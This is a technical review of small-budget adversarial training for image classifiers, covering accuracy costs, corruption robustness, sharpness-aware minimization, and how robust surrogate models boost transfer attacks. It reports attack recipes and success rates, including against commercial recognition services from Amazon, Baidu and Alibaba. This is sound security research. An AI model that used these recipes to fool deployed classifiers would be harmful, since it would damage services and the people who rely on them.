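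The linear formula errs in the other direction, by predicting too much transfer. A target like the model in the example becomes undecided after a perturbation of 0.23 along its own gradient, so along a direction with cosine 0.14 it would take 1.6. An L2 attack of length 24.3 is fifteen times as long and should almost never fail. Yet in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the plain iterated attack on ResNet-50 at 16/255 fools VGG-16 on only 36.5% of images. (That attack follows the gradient's sign, so it differs slightly from the one in the formula.) This suggests that the starting cosine is not the main obstacle. Real losses curve well within the length of the attack, and after a few steps an iterated attack follows gradients at points where the two models may agree less than they did at the clean image.

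A smoother surrogate should help here, because its gradient changes slowly and so keeps the attack closer to its initial direction. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that transfer rises and then falls with the training budget because smoothness improves fast at small budgets and then levels off, while gradient similarity declines throughout. They attribute the decline to a shift in the training data, because adversarial training adds images that lie off the surface on which natural images cluster, and the target has never trained on such images. The bounds are compatible with this account, but we cannot derive the best budget from them, or even prove that one exists, because that depends on how fast each quantity changes in real networks.

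## Small budgets as a defence: robustness gained and accuracy lost

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy and adds some resistance to attack, both by amounts that depend on the training budget. At small budgets, the loss of accuracy is small, and the model resists perturbations up to a few times the training budget better than one might expect. Small-budget training probably gives almost no protection against the much larger perturbations of a serious attack.

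### Clean accuracy on ImageNet

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) give the most complete record of the accuracy lost in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* ("Transfer" in the title refers to reusing a network on a new task, not to transfer attacks.) They trained four residual networks on ImageNet, both with standard training and with adversarial training at nine L2 budgets, and released all the models. Two of the networks are versions of ResNet-50 with layers two and four times as wide. Every run started from scratch and lasted 90 passes through the data, and adversarial training used three attack steps per update. The table gives clean accuracy in percent.

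| Training budget (L2) | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, 2× wide | ResNet-50, 4× wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 69.8 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 77.9 |
| 0.01 | 69.9 | 75.7 | 77.3 | 78.0 |
| 0.03 | 69.2 | 75.8 | 77.3 | 77.9 |
| 0.05 | 69.2 | 75.6 | 77.2 | 77.8 |
| 0.1 | 68.8 | 74.8 | 76.7 | 77.6 |
| 0.25 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| 0.5 | 65.5 | 73.2 | 75.1 | 76.5 |
| 1 | 62.3 | 70.4 | 73.4 | 75.5 |
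| 3 | 53.1 | 62.8 | 66.9 | 69.7 |
| 5 | 45.6 | 56.1 | 60.9 | 65.2 |

Up to a budget of 0.05, no network loses more than 0.7 points of accuracy, and the wide ones stay within 0.3 points above or below standard training. Differences that small could easily come from the randomness of training. At 0.1, the two narrower networks lose about one point and the wide ones a quarter of a point. The loss then grows steadily with the budget, but much faster for small networks. At a budget of 1, ResNet-18 loses 7.5 points and the widest network loses 2.4. Which budgets count as small therefore depends partly on the network, and spare capacity seems to reduce the loss.

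Salman and colleagues also trained models with L∞ budgets. With a limit of 4/255 per colour value, ResNet-50 reaches 63.9% accuracy. This limit allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 6.1, yet the model is nearly eight points more accurate than the one trained with an L2 budget of 5. Unlike an L∞ adversary, an L2 adversary can concentrate its whole budget on the few values that matter most, so comparing the budgets by maximum L2 length makes L∞ training look harsher than it is.

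### How much robustness a small budget buys

Salman and colleagues were studying fine-tuning and did not report robust accuracy for these models. To see both the robustness gained and the accuracy lost in one experiment, we have to turn to smaller images. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They attacked every model with ten steps of PGD and averaged the results over three runs. Their L2 budgets range from 16/255 to 128/255, or 0.063 to 0.50 in the units used here.

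| Training budget (L2) | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10, L2 attack of 0.125 | CIFAR-10, L∞ attack of 2/255 | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100, L2 attack of 0.125 | CIFAR-100, L∞ attack of 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 94.6 | 51.7 | 8.9 | 76.9 | 21.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.063 | 94.5 | 84.5 | 61.7 | 74.8 | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| 0.125 | 93.7 | 86.7 | 70.9 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 40.6 |
| 0.25 | 92.7 | 87.5 | 75.2 | 70.7 | 60.7 | 45.9 |
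| 0.50 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 78.4 | 67.4 | 60.4 | 48.7 |

On CIFAR-10, training with the smallest budget lowers clean accuracy by 0.1 points and raises robust accuracy by 33 points against an L2 attack twice the size of that budget. Making the budget eight times larger raises robust accuracy by less than three more points. On CIFAR-100, the smallest budget lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raises robust accuracy by 36.5 points.

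Robust accuracy levels off as the budget grows because it depends on both how often the model is right without an attack and how often a right answer survives one. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives the share of correct answers that survive. On CIFAR-100, under the L2 attack, this share is 28% for the standard model, 77% at a budget of 0.063 and 90% at 0.50. Larger budgets keep making the model more stable, but they also reduce the number of answers it gets right before the attack.

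Larger budgets still help against the stronger L∞ attack. A change of 2/255 in every value has an L2 length of 0.43, seven times the smallest training budget, yet the CIFAR-10 model trained with that smallest budget classifies 61.7% of the attacked images correctly, down from 82.2% at 1/255. Protection therefore extends well beyond the training radius, but it fades quickly.

### Small budgets beside strong defences

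The usual test of a strong defence on CIFAR-10 is an L∞ attack of 8/255, four times the larger of the two L∞ attacks above. Wei and colleagues did not test at that size, but a model that loses 20 points between 1/255 and 2/255 is unlikely to keep much accuracy at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network had 45.8% robust accuracy at 8/255.

Defences have improved a great deal since. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks them by accuracy under AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks that is harder to resist than PGD alone. A copy of the ranking in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, lists the leading model at 93.27% clean and 71.07% robust accuracy, and the runner-up at 93.25% and 70.69%. Both entries are from 2023, so the record is probably higher now. Both models are very large networks trained with an extra 50 million synthetic images.

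These figures weaken the case for small budgets as a defence on CIFAR-10. The leading model is only about a point less accurate on clean images than the small-budget network in the table, and it withstands a far larger attack. But this compares a huge network trained on a huge dataset with a small network trained on 50,000 images, and the same resources would presumably raise the accuracy of standard training too. A small budget is mainly attractive to someone who has an ordinary network, no extra data and little accuracy to spare. The trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy remains. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an add-on that raises an adversarially trained ResNet-18's accuracy under a combination of attacks by 4.99%, with a modest loss of clean accuracy that the paper describes as common.

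### Common corruptions

Most images that a deployed classifier misclassifies are blurred, noisy or badly lit rather than adversarial. Researchers long doubted that adversarial training helps with such images. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that L∞ adversarial training can strongly reduce accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images, especially those with fog or altered contrast.

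Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, attributed much of this to the size of the budget. Earlier researchers had used published robust models, which were trained with large budgets. Kireev and colleagues instead tested a range of budgets on 15 synthetic corruptions at five levels of severity. On CIFAR-10, standard training gave 74.6% accuracy on corrupted images. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lowered this to 73.8%, while 1/255 raised it to 82.7%. The best L2 budget, 0.1, gave 83.4% on corrupted images and 93.6% on clean ones, compared with 95.1% on clean images for standard training. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on corrupted images also fell, from 16.6% to 10.5%.

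The benefit nearly vanishes on larger images. On 100 classes of ImageNet, the best L2 budget raised corruption accuracy from 47.5% to 48.4%. Using noisy copies for half the training images gave 55.2%, though this comparison is a little unfair because noise is one of the test corruptions. AugMix, which blends several distorted versions of each image, gave 52.3%. Kireev and colleagues present adversarial training as a strong baseline that can be combined with such methods, and that seems right on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, someone concerned only with corruptions would do better to start with the augmentations.

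Kireev and colleagues observed that the corruptions have L2 lengths about ten times the best training budget, so training against tiny worst-case changes alters the model's response to much larger ordinary ones. They also tuned an explicit penalty on the input gradient. It helped much less than adversarial training, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found the two nearly interchangeable as defences for a small convolutional network. For corruptions, and on a residual network, adversarial training with a budget of 0.1 apparently has an effect that the first-order term alone does not capture.

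Zhang, He and colleagues report much lower accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images than Kireev and colleagues do for the same kind of network: 34.9% with standard training, 23.1% with an L2 budget of 0.50 and 15.7% with an L∞ budget of 8/255. They used nine corruptions at the middle severity, but that can hardly explain a gap of 40 to 60 points. In their results, a moderate change in brightness cuts the L∞ model's accuracy from 84.5% to 16.1%, which is hard to believe because such a change barely affects human recognition. An error in preparing the corrupted images would explain these results. Kireev and colleagues' figures seem much more reliable.

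### Fine-tuning on new tasks

People often adapt a network trained on ImageNet to another task, either by freezing it and training a new final layer or by continuing to train all its weights. Salman and colleagues did both on 12 datasets, starting from each of their models. The table gives accuracy in percent for a frozen ResNet-50 on four of the datasets. The last two rows show results for the pets and food datasets after the images were shrunk to 32 by 32 and enlarged again.

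| Dataset | Standard | Budget 0.1 | Budget 1 | Budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6 | 85.4 | 92.9 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.9 | 65.6 | 77.1 | 79.4 |
| Pets | 90.9 | 91.1 | 87.8 | 82.5 |
| Food | 65.5 | 65.0 | 62.9 | 58.9 |
| Pets, shrunk | 54.0 | 59.6 | 70.2 | 69.4 |
| Food, shrunk | 36.5 | 40.9 | 46.2 | 46.5 |

Large budgets help a lot on the CIFAR images and hurt on photographs of pets and dishes. Salman and colleagues suspected that resolution explained the difference. A CIFAR image enlarged to 224 by 224 has no fine detail, so a network that ignores fine detail loses nothing, whereas telling two breeds of cat apart may depend on that detail. Results on shrunken images support this explanation, because pets and food also do best with budgets of 1 or 3 once the detail is gone. At full resolution, most of the datasets did best with budgets around ten times smaller than the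 CIFAR ones, and the gain over standard training was often a point or less.

Updating all the weights narrows the differences. ResNet-50 then reaches 85.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100 starting from the standard model, and 87.1% starting from the model trained with a budget of 1.

A budget of 0.01 raises the widest network's frozen-feature accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.8% to 89.9%, but changes accuracy for the other three architectures by between −1.6 and +2.5 points. It seems unlikely that such a small change to training would have so large an effect in only one network. Perhaps the standard version of that network differs from the others in some further way. Salman and colleagues' headline comparison uses the best architecture for each kind of training, so this anomaly probably makes the robust models look better than they should.

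### Sharpness-aware minimization as a defence

Zhang, He and colleagues found that SAM, which perturbs weights instead of images, yields some robustness as well as higher clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, standard training reached 76.0% clean and 3.4% robust accuracy, SAM reached 78.7% and 25.4%, and L2 adversarial training reached 64.2% and 57.5%. Robust accuracy was measured using AutoAttack with an L2 limit of 32/255 (about 0.125).

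That table compares SAM with a weak baseline and an expensive rival. Its standard model comes from Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the method that SAM normally modifies, does better. And the adversarially trained model has a budget of 128/255, four times the attack. Elsewhere in the paper are the rows that make a fairer comparison:

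| Training on CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, Adam | 76.0 | 3.4 |
| Standard, SGD | 76.5 | 11.4 |
| SAM, radius 0.4 | 78.7 | 25.4 |
| SAM, radius 0.5 | 77.8 | 30.1 |
| Adversarial, L2 budget 16/255 | 74.3 | 57.9 |
| Adversarial, L2 budget 32/255 | 72.5 | 57.2 |
| Adversarial, L2 budget 64/255 | 69.0 | 57.3 |
| Adversarial, L2 budget 128/255 | 64.2 | 57.5 |

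SAM's gain in robust accuracy over SGD shrinks from 22 points to 14. Adversarial training with the smallest budget is as robust as with the largest, and ten points more accurate on clean images. Compared with SAM at radius 0.4, its clean accuracy is 4.4 points lower and its robust accuracy is 32.5 points higher. The case for adversarial training is even stronger on CIFAR-10, where Wei and colleagues measured 94.7% clean and 64.4% robust accuracy for SAM at the same radius, and 94.5% and 84.5% for adversarial training at 16/255.

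Those CIFAR-10 figures come from PGD, which overstates SAM's robustness. In Zhang, He and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 experiments, switching from ten-step PGD to AutoAttack lowers the SAM model's robust accuracy from 58.6% to 51.8% and the SGD model's from 41.5% to 31.7%, while the adversarially trained model stays at 84.8%. The SAM and SGD models score higher under PGD partly because it misses some perturbations that would fool them.

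SAM improves robustness across settings, though often only slightly. On CIFAR-10, it adds 2.4 points of robust accuracy to a wide residual network and 2.9 to a vision transformer, compared with 11.9 for the 18-layer network. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, it raises robust accuracy from 2.5% to 10.3%. In a test on film reviews, where the attacker swaps words, it cuts one attack's success rate from 22.7% to 17.1%. Against an attack that rearranges pixels instead of adding a bounded perturbation, a SAM model keeps 8.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, slightly more than the 5.7% kept by the model with the smallest L2 budget.

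Zhang, He and colleagues recommend SAM as a substitute for adversarial training that needs less compute, for use when accuracy matters more. They are right about accuracy, because SAM raises clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and every adversarial budget lowers it. However, their compute comparison assumes ten PGD steps per update. Kireev and colleagues point out that at small budgets a single attack step works as well as many, which reduces the compute for adversarial training to about twice that of standard training, the same as SAM.

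### The two-feature model

Zhang, He and colleagues explain SAM's robustness with their toy case of one robust feature and many weak ones. In symbols, the robust feature $x_1$ equals the label $y=\pm1$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise, and each of $n$ weak features is normal with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. A linear classifier predicts the sign of

$$w\,x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{n+1},$$

so $w$ measures its reliance on the robust feature. Multiplied by $y$, the sum of the weak features has mean $\eta n$ and variance $n$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the accuracy is therefore

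$$A(w) = p\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\eta n + w}{\sqrt n}\right) + (1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\eta n - w}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $e^{2\eta w} = p/(1-p)$, so standard training ends at

$$w^* = \frac{\ln p - \ln(1-p)}{2\eta}.$$

Now let an adversary move every weak feature by $\epsilon < \eta$ against the label. (In the derivation the robust feature stays fixed.) The mean shift drops from $\eta$ to $\eta-\epsilon$ and nothing else changes, so adversarial training ends at

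$$w_{AT} = \frac{\eta}{\eta-\epsilon}\,w^*.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, $n = 1000$ and $p = 0.95$, $w^*$ is 14.7. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.05 doubles $w^*$. This raises accuracy against an attack of that size from 97.4% to 98.1% and lowers clean accuracy from 99.97% to 99.93%.

SAM instead chooses the $w$ that maximises the lowest accuracy in the interval of radius $\rho$ around it. Accuracy rises to a peak at $w^*$ and then falls, so the lowest accuracy is always at one end of the interval, and the best interval has equal accuracy at both ends. Accuracy falls slightly more slowly to the right of the peak than to the left, so the centre of the best interval is to the right of $w^*$. SAM therefore also relies more on the robust feature.

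How much more is another matter. Zhang, He and colleagues give a factor of about $1+\tfrac23\rho^2$. For a radius of 0.3 this is 1.06, and adversarial training would produce the same factor with a budget of $0.1\times(1-1/1.06)$, or about 0.006. But their proof loses a term on the way. Near the peak, the slope of the accuracy at $w^*+t$ is proportional to $-t\,e^{-(w^*+t)^2/2n}$, and they write the exponential without the $2n$. With it restored, setting the accuracy equal at the two ends gives

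$$w_{SAM} \approx w^*\left(1+\frac{\rho^2}{3n}\right).$$

In the example the factor is 1.00003, and the equivalent training budget is about 0.000003. The published factor can't be right here, because it would move $w$ by 0.88, almost three times the radius. Both ends of the interval would then lie to the right of the peak, where their accuracies can't be equal.

The toy model thus predicts the right direction of effect, but the effect is far too small to explain the 14 points that SAM gains over SGD on CIFAR-100. SAM may still favour robust features, because the model leaves out most of what SAM does. Only one weight moves in the model, while real SAM perturbs every layer at once. The model also starts with the two kinds of feature, which a deep network would have to learn. Finally, its score is linear, so it can show a classifier shifting its reliance from one feature to another but has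 no curvature for either kind of training to remove.

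## Experiments that vary the training budget of the surrogate

The ResNet-50 models that Salman and colleagues released share an architecture, training data and training recipe, and differ only in their training budgets. If the same attack transfers better from one model than from another, the training budget is therefore the likely reason. Springer and colleagues attacked all ten models, whose L2 training budgets range from 0 to 5.

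### Targeted attacks from ResNet-50

Springer and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet validation images, each from a different class, and assigned each image a different wrong class as its target. They ran an iterated sign attack for 300 steps with a limit of 16/255, and added three techniques from earlier work on transfer. The attack randomly resizes, crops and flips the image before computing each gradient, it blurs the gradient slightly, and it uses momentum. All three make an attack depend less on details specific to the surrogate, so the attack was strong even with the standard surrogate.

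The attack also needs a loss. Let $z_j$ be the logit of class $j$, the raw score from which the network computes its probabilities. The cross-entropy loss for the chosen label $t$ is

$$-\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

An attacker can lower it by raising the chosen label's logit or by lowering the others. The logit loss keeps only the first term, $-z_t$. With this loss, Springer and colleagues measured the following targeted transfer success rates, in percent.

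| Target model | Standard surrogate | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 15.3 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| Average of eight convolutional targets | 43.2 | 72.6 | 57.4 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

(CLIP is a transformer trained to match images with their captions. It classifies an image by choosing the label whose text fits best.)

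Training the surrogate with a budget of 0.1 lowers its clean accuracy by one point and raises the average success rate of targeted attacks on convolutional targets by 29 points. Springer and colleagues count successes in a way that inflates their untargeted rates, but this hardly affects the targeted rates, because the targets almost never give the chosen wrong label to an unaltered image.

Across the ten budgets, attack success on every convolutional target peaked at a budget of about 0.1. At a budget of 1, the surrogate was worse than the standard one against two of the eight, DenseNet121 and NASNetLarge, and success kept falling at budgets of 3 and 5. Springer and colleagues suggest that a surrogate trained with a large budget does not use many of the non-robust features that standard targets rely on, so attacks made on it do not change those features.

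The gain varies a lot between targets. It is smallest for DenseNet121, where the standard surrogate already does well, and largest for ResNet-50 V2, which was the hardest of the eight targets for the standard surrogate. ResNet-50 V2 is a revised version of the surrogate's own architecture, so architectural similarity evidently did not predict transfer well here.

The best surrogates for attacking transformers are trained with a larger budget, which Springer and colleagues put nearer 0.5 to 1. Raising the budget from 0.1 to 1 changes success on ViT by only 2.6 points, which could be chance in a sample of 1,000 images, but it more than doubles success on CLIP and lowers success on all eight convolutional targets. Transformers may require a larger budget because they share few non-robust features with standard convolutional networks, so an attack that transfers between the two has to change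 more robust features. An attacker who does not know the target's architecture might choose a budget between the two optima.

### The best budget depends on the attack

The peak at 0.1 depends on the loss as well as the surrogates. When Springer and colleagues used cross-entropy instead of the logit loss, the surrogate with a budget of 1 did better than the one with 0.1 on six of the eight convolutional targets. The table gives average success rates over those eight targets for the three losses they tried. The second loss combines a different measure of distance from the chosen label with a term that pushes the image away from its original label.

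| Attack loss | Standard surrogate | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.8 | 53.5 | 61.2 |
| Poincaré distance with triplet term | 23.2 | 57.7 | 51.7 |
| Logit | 43.2 | 72.6 | 57.4 |

It is unclear why the loss should move the peak. Part of the explanation may be that cross-entropy hardly changes once the surrogate gives the chosen label a probability close to 1, whereas the logit can keep rising. A more robust surrogate takes longer to reach that point, so cross-entropy would remain useful for longer. But the shrinking gradient can't be the whole explanation, because this attack rescales every gradient and then uses only the signs, which means a tiny gradient moves the image as far as a large one.

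Every loss works better when the surrogate is trained with a small budget, and the weaker losses improve more. Plain cross-entropy on the surrogate with a budget of 0.1 beats the logit loss on the standard surrogate, 53.5% to 43.2%. An attacker using cross-entropy on a standard surrogate would therefore gain more from replacing the surrogate than from switching to the logit loss.

### Robust targets

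Springer and colleagues also attacked ImageNet models that had been adversarially trained with a budget of 3. The attack perturbations were much larger than those used to train these targets, but examples made on the standard surrogate still did not transfer to them. Success rose substantially with the surrogate's training budget, even at budgets where success on standard targets was already falling.

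The likely reason is that a robust target gives little weight to non-robust features. An attack on a standard surrogate uses much of its perturbation to change those features, which has little effect on the target. On a more robust surrogate, the attack has to change features that the target also uses. This would also explain Mądry and colleagues' finding that images from an adversarially trained copy of their CIFAR-10 network did more damage than images from a standard copy.

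The effect appears even when the target was trained with a very small budget. Zhang and colleagues attacked VGG16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 0.01 and 0.05. They compared a standard ResNet-18 surrogate with one trained in the same way as the target. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Target's training budget | Untargeted, standard surrogate | Untargeted, matching surrogate | Targeted, standard surrogate | Targeted, matching surrogate |
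|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 51.3 | 77.0 | 20.2 | 43.0 |
| 0.05 | 22.5 | 69.6 | 4.8 | 35.5 |

On a CIFAR-10 image, a budget of 0.05 is an average change of 0.23 grey levels. Raising the target's budget from 0.01 to 0.05 more than halves the success rate of untargeted attacks from a standard surrogate. Small budgets offer some defence against transfer attacks from standard surrogates, but most of this protection disappears if the attacker trains a surrogate with a similar budget. Such surrogates also work better on standard targets, so an attacker has good reason to train one anyway.

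### Repeated training runs on smaller datasets

Springer and colleagues had only one model for each budget, so some differences between neighbouring budgets may come from randomness in training. Zhang and colleagues trained three surrogates at every budget, each from a different random seed. On CIFAR-10 they trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch with budgets of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, with budgets of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. ImageNette images have about 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10 images, so the two ranges are nearly the same when expressed as average change per value.

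On both datasets, transfer rose and then fell as the training budget increased. The best training budget differed between datasets and between attack budgets. Zhang and colleagues then compared a small-budget surrogate with a standard one in more detail. The table gives untargeted success rates in percent for PGD, averaged over the three seeds, with the standard surrogate first in each pair.

| Dataset and target | Attack budget 4/255 | Attack budget 8/255 | Attack budget 16/255 |
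|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 54.3 / 59.0 | 79.9 / 87.8 | 92.8 / 96.9 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 42.3 / 50.3 | 71.4 / 82.7 | 90.6 / 95.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Inception-v3 | 53.6 / 53.3 | 80.1 / 84.7 | 93.3 / 96.0 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 70.7 / 65.3 | 93.0 / 92.2 | 98.6 / 98.6 |
| ImageNette, VGG16 | 11.2 / 14.7 | 28.7 / 52.1 | 61.7 / 96.5 |
| ImageNette, DenseNet121 | 17.5 / 20.5 | 42.7 / 68.7 | 81.4 / 98.8 |
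| ImageNette, MobileNetV2 | 7.6 / 15.3 | 18.3 / 59.3 | 49.3 / 97.5 |
| ImageNette, Xception | 8.7 / 15.7 | 18.5 / 52.3 | 44.1 / 95.7 |

On ImageNette at 16/255, the small-budget surrogate fools every target on more than 95% of images, while the standard one fools them on 44% to 81%. Targeted attacks gain even more at that perturbation size. Averaged over the four targets, switching from the standard to the small-budget surrogate raises their success rate from 33% to 89% on ImageNette and from 64% to 78% on CIFAR-10.

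The advantage shrinks as the attack gets smaller. At 4/255, the average untargeted gain is about 5 points on ImageNette and 2 on CIFAR-10. Targeted attacks of this size on ImageNette barely work from either surrogate (2.2% and 2.5% on average). Small-budget training therefore mostly helps attackers who can make fairly large changes.

The two kinds of attack, three attack budgets and eight targets give 48 comparisons. The small-budget surrogate does better than the standard one in 41, ties in two and does worse in five. Four of those five are against DenseNet121, which was also the target with the smallest gain in the ImageNet experiment. The clearest is the untargeted attack on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, where the small-budget surrogate reaches 65.3% and the standard one 70.7%. The error bars, 2.7 and 2.0 points, don't quite overlap, so the difference is probably real.

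One possible cause is that the surrogate resists some attacks at 4/255, which leaves the attacker with fewer adversarial examples to transfer. On a CIFAR-10 image, a 4/255 attack has an L2 length of at most 0.87, which is within the range of training budgets that Zhang and colleagues tried. Even the smallest budget that Wei and colleagues tried gave a CIFAR-10 network considerable protection against attacks half that size. On ImageNette, the same attack can have an L2 length of 6.1, and there the small-budget surrogate wins all twelve untargeted comparisons.

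The loss to DenseNet121 also depends on the attack. With AutoAttack instead of PGD, the small-budget surrogate is ahead, 61.0% to 58.6%, although the error bars overlap widely. Its average lead across the four CIFAR-10 targets at 4/255 grows from 2 points to 10, mostly because AutoAttack examples made on the standard surrogate transfer much worse than PGD examples do. AutoAttack looks for any misclassification, whereas PGD keeps raising the model's loss after it has found one. A small and rather specific change is often enough to make a standard model misclassify an image, and that change may well not affect another model.

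### What the sweeps establish about cause

In both sweeps the researchers changed the training budget and held the architecture, data and attack fixed, so the results are evidence that the budget caused the differences. The error bars over three seeds reach nearly 8 points for targeted attacks from small-budget CIFAR-10 surrogates. Differences of a few points between neighbouring budgets in the ImageNet sweep could therefore easily be noise, but the average gain of 29 points at a budget of 0.1 is too large to be noise. The ImageNette error bars may be too small because those surrogates all started from pre-trained weights.

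Changing the budget changes several properties of the surrogate at once, including its clean accuracy, its curvature and the features it uses, so a sweep over budgets alone can't separate their effects. Clean accuracy is the easiest to rule out as the source of the improvement, because transfer on ImageNette improved even though accuracy fell slightly, from 96.7% for the standard surrogate to 96.0% for the small-budget one. Neither sweep included a control trained with random noise of the same L2 length, which would show whether the perturbations have to be adversarial.

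### Commercial services

Zhang and colleagues also sent ImageNette examples to the image recognition services of Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba, whose models and training data are unknown. They used a standard surrogate and surrogates with budgets of 1 and 5. These are the untargeted success rates in percent:

| Service and attack budget | Standard surrogate | Training budget 1 | Training budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
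| Amazon, 8/255 | 9.4 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Baidu, 8/255 | 30.0 | 38.2 | 22.2 |
| Alibaba, 8/255 | 18.6 | 35.0 | 15.6 |
| Amazon, 16/255 | 13.4 | 24.0 | 16.0 |
| Baidu, 16/255 | 53.8 | 60.4 | 53.4 |
| Alibaba, 16/255 | 52.2 | 82.6 | 60.0 |

A training budget of 1 gives the best result in every row. Zhang and colleagues conclude that large budgets make transfer worse. This is true compared with a budget of 1, but compared with standard training, the effect depends on the size of the attack. At 8/255, the surrogate with a budget of 5 does worse than the standard one on all three services, while at 16/255 it does better on two and about equally well on the third. Making the surrogate more robust seems to hurt transfer less when the attack is larger, which fits the finding that the best training budget varies with the attack budget.

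The targeted results are harder to interpret. On Amazon's service at 8/255, the targeted success rate from the standard surrogate is 23.0%, more than twice the untargeted rate. Targeted attacks normally succeed much less often, so the two rates must count successes differently. Among the targeted results, a training budget of 1 again does best for each service and attack budget.

### A tenth of the best ImageNet budget

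A budget of 0.01, at the bottom of the range, amounts to an average change of 0.007 grey levels per value on a 224 by 224 image. In *Everywhere Attack*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) made targeted examples on a ResNet-50 trained with this budget and, in a separate experiment, on a standard ResNet-50. They used 1,000 images, a limit of 16 grey levels and 200 steps. The models they attacked included Swin, a newer vision transformer than ViT. The table gives success rates in percent for two of the six attacks they tried. The second, clean feature mixup, is the strongest of the six. It mixes features from other images into the surrogate's internal activations during the attack.

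| Target | Logit, standard | Logit, budget 0.01 | Feature mixup, standard | Feature mixup, budget 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 9.1 | 26.1 | 41.4 | 51.8 |
| DenseNet121 | 70.0 | 78.6 | 83.3 | 85.6 |
| VGG16 | 61.9 | 55.9 | 77.2 | 74.7 |
| Swin | 13.4 | 23.2 | 41.5 | 47.5 |
| Average | 38.6 | 46.0 | 60.9 | 64.9 |

On average, the surrogate with a budget of 0.01 does best with all six attacks, by 4 to 9 points, and it loses almost no clean accuracy. The gain is much smaller than the 29 points that Springer and colleagues found at 0.1, as one might expect from a budget ten times smaller.

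On VGG16, however, the standard surrogate outperforms the robust one with five of the six attacks. In the experiment by Springer and colleagues, VGG16 was among the targets on which a robust surrogate helped most. Part of the discrepancy comes from the standard surrogates. With the logit loss, the standard ResNet-50 of Zeng and colleagues fools VGG16 on 61.9% of images, compared with 40.0% for the one Springer and colleagues used. The images, the number of steps and the version of VGG16 all differ, and the standard ResNet-50s may have had different training recipes. If the standard and robust surrogates had different recipes, that would also weaken the comparison in the table, which is less well controlled than the two sweeps.

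Zeng and colleagues were mainly interested in a new attack that divides the image into 16 blocks, picks nine at random at each step, and attacks each of them separately as well as the whole image. This is meant to spread evidence for the chosen label across the image, because different models rely on different parts of it. Adding this scheme to the logit attack raises the standard surrogate's average from 38.6% to 49.7%, a larger gain than a training budget of 0.01 gives. Using both raises the average to 55.9%, so their gains overlap only partly. But when the new scheme is combined with feature mixup, a budget of 0.01 adds little, raising the average from 69.8% with the standard surrogate to 71.2% with the robust one.

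### Surrogates trained on twenty images

An attacker may lack a trained classifier, or even labelled images from which to train one. Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations*, trained surrogates for this situation on no more than 20 images each. Their surrogates are autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. The training works as follows:

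1. Perturb each image in a single step, within a limit of 2/255 per value, so as to increase the error of the reconstruction.
2. Rotate the perturbed image, or cut it into pieces and shuffle them like a jigsaw. Do the same to the clean image.
3. Train the autoencoder to restore the original image from both versions, and to give both versions similar internal features.

To attack a classifier, Malik and colleagues change each value in an image by up to 0.1, or 25.5 grey levels, in the direction that most disrupts the image's reconstruction. In a third variant, which does use labels, the autoencoder has to produce a typical image of the same class instead of the original.

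Malik and colleagues tried three training budgets and compared their method with an earlier one that has no adversarial step. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of seven convolutional ImageNet classifiers on the attacked images, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Training task | Earlier method | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 43.3 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
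| Jigsaw | 43.7 | 24.8 | 27.8 | 35.9 |
| Typical image of the class | 29.3 | 22.8 | 22.3 | 24.0 |

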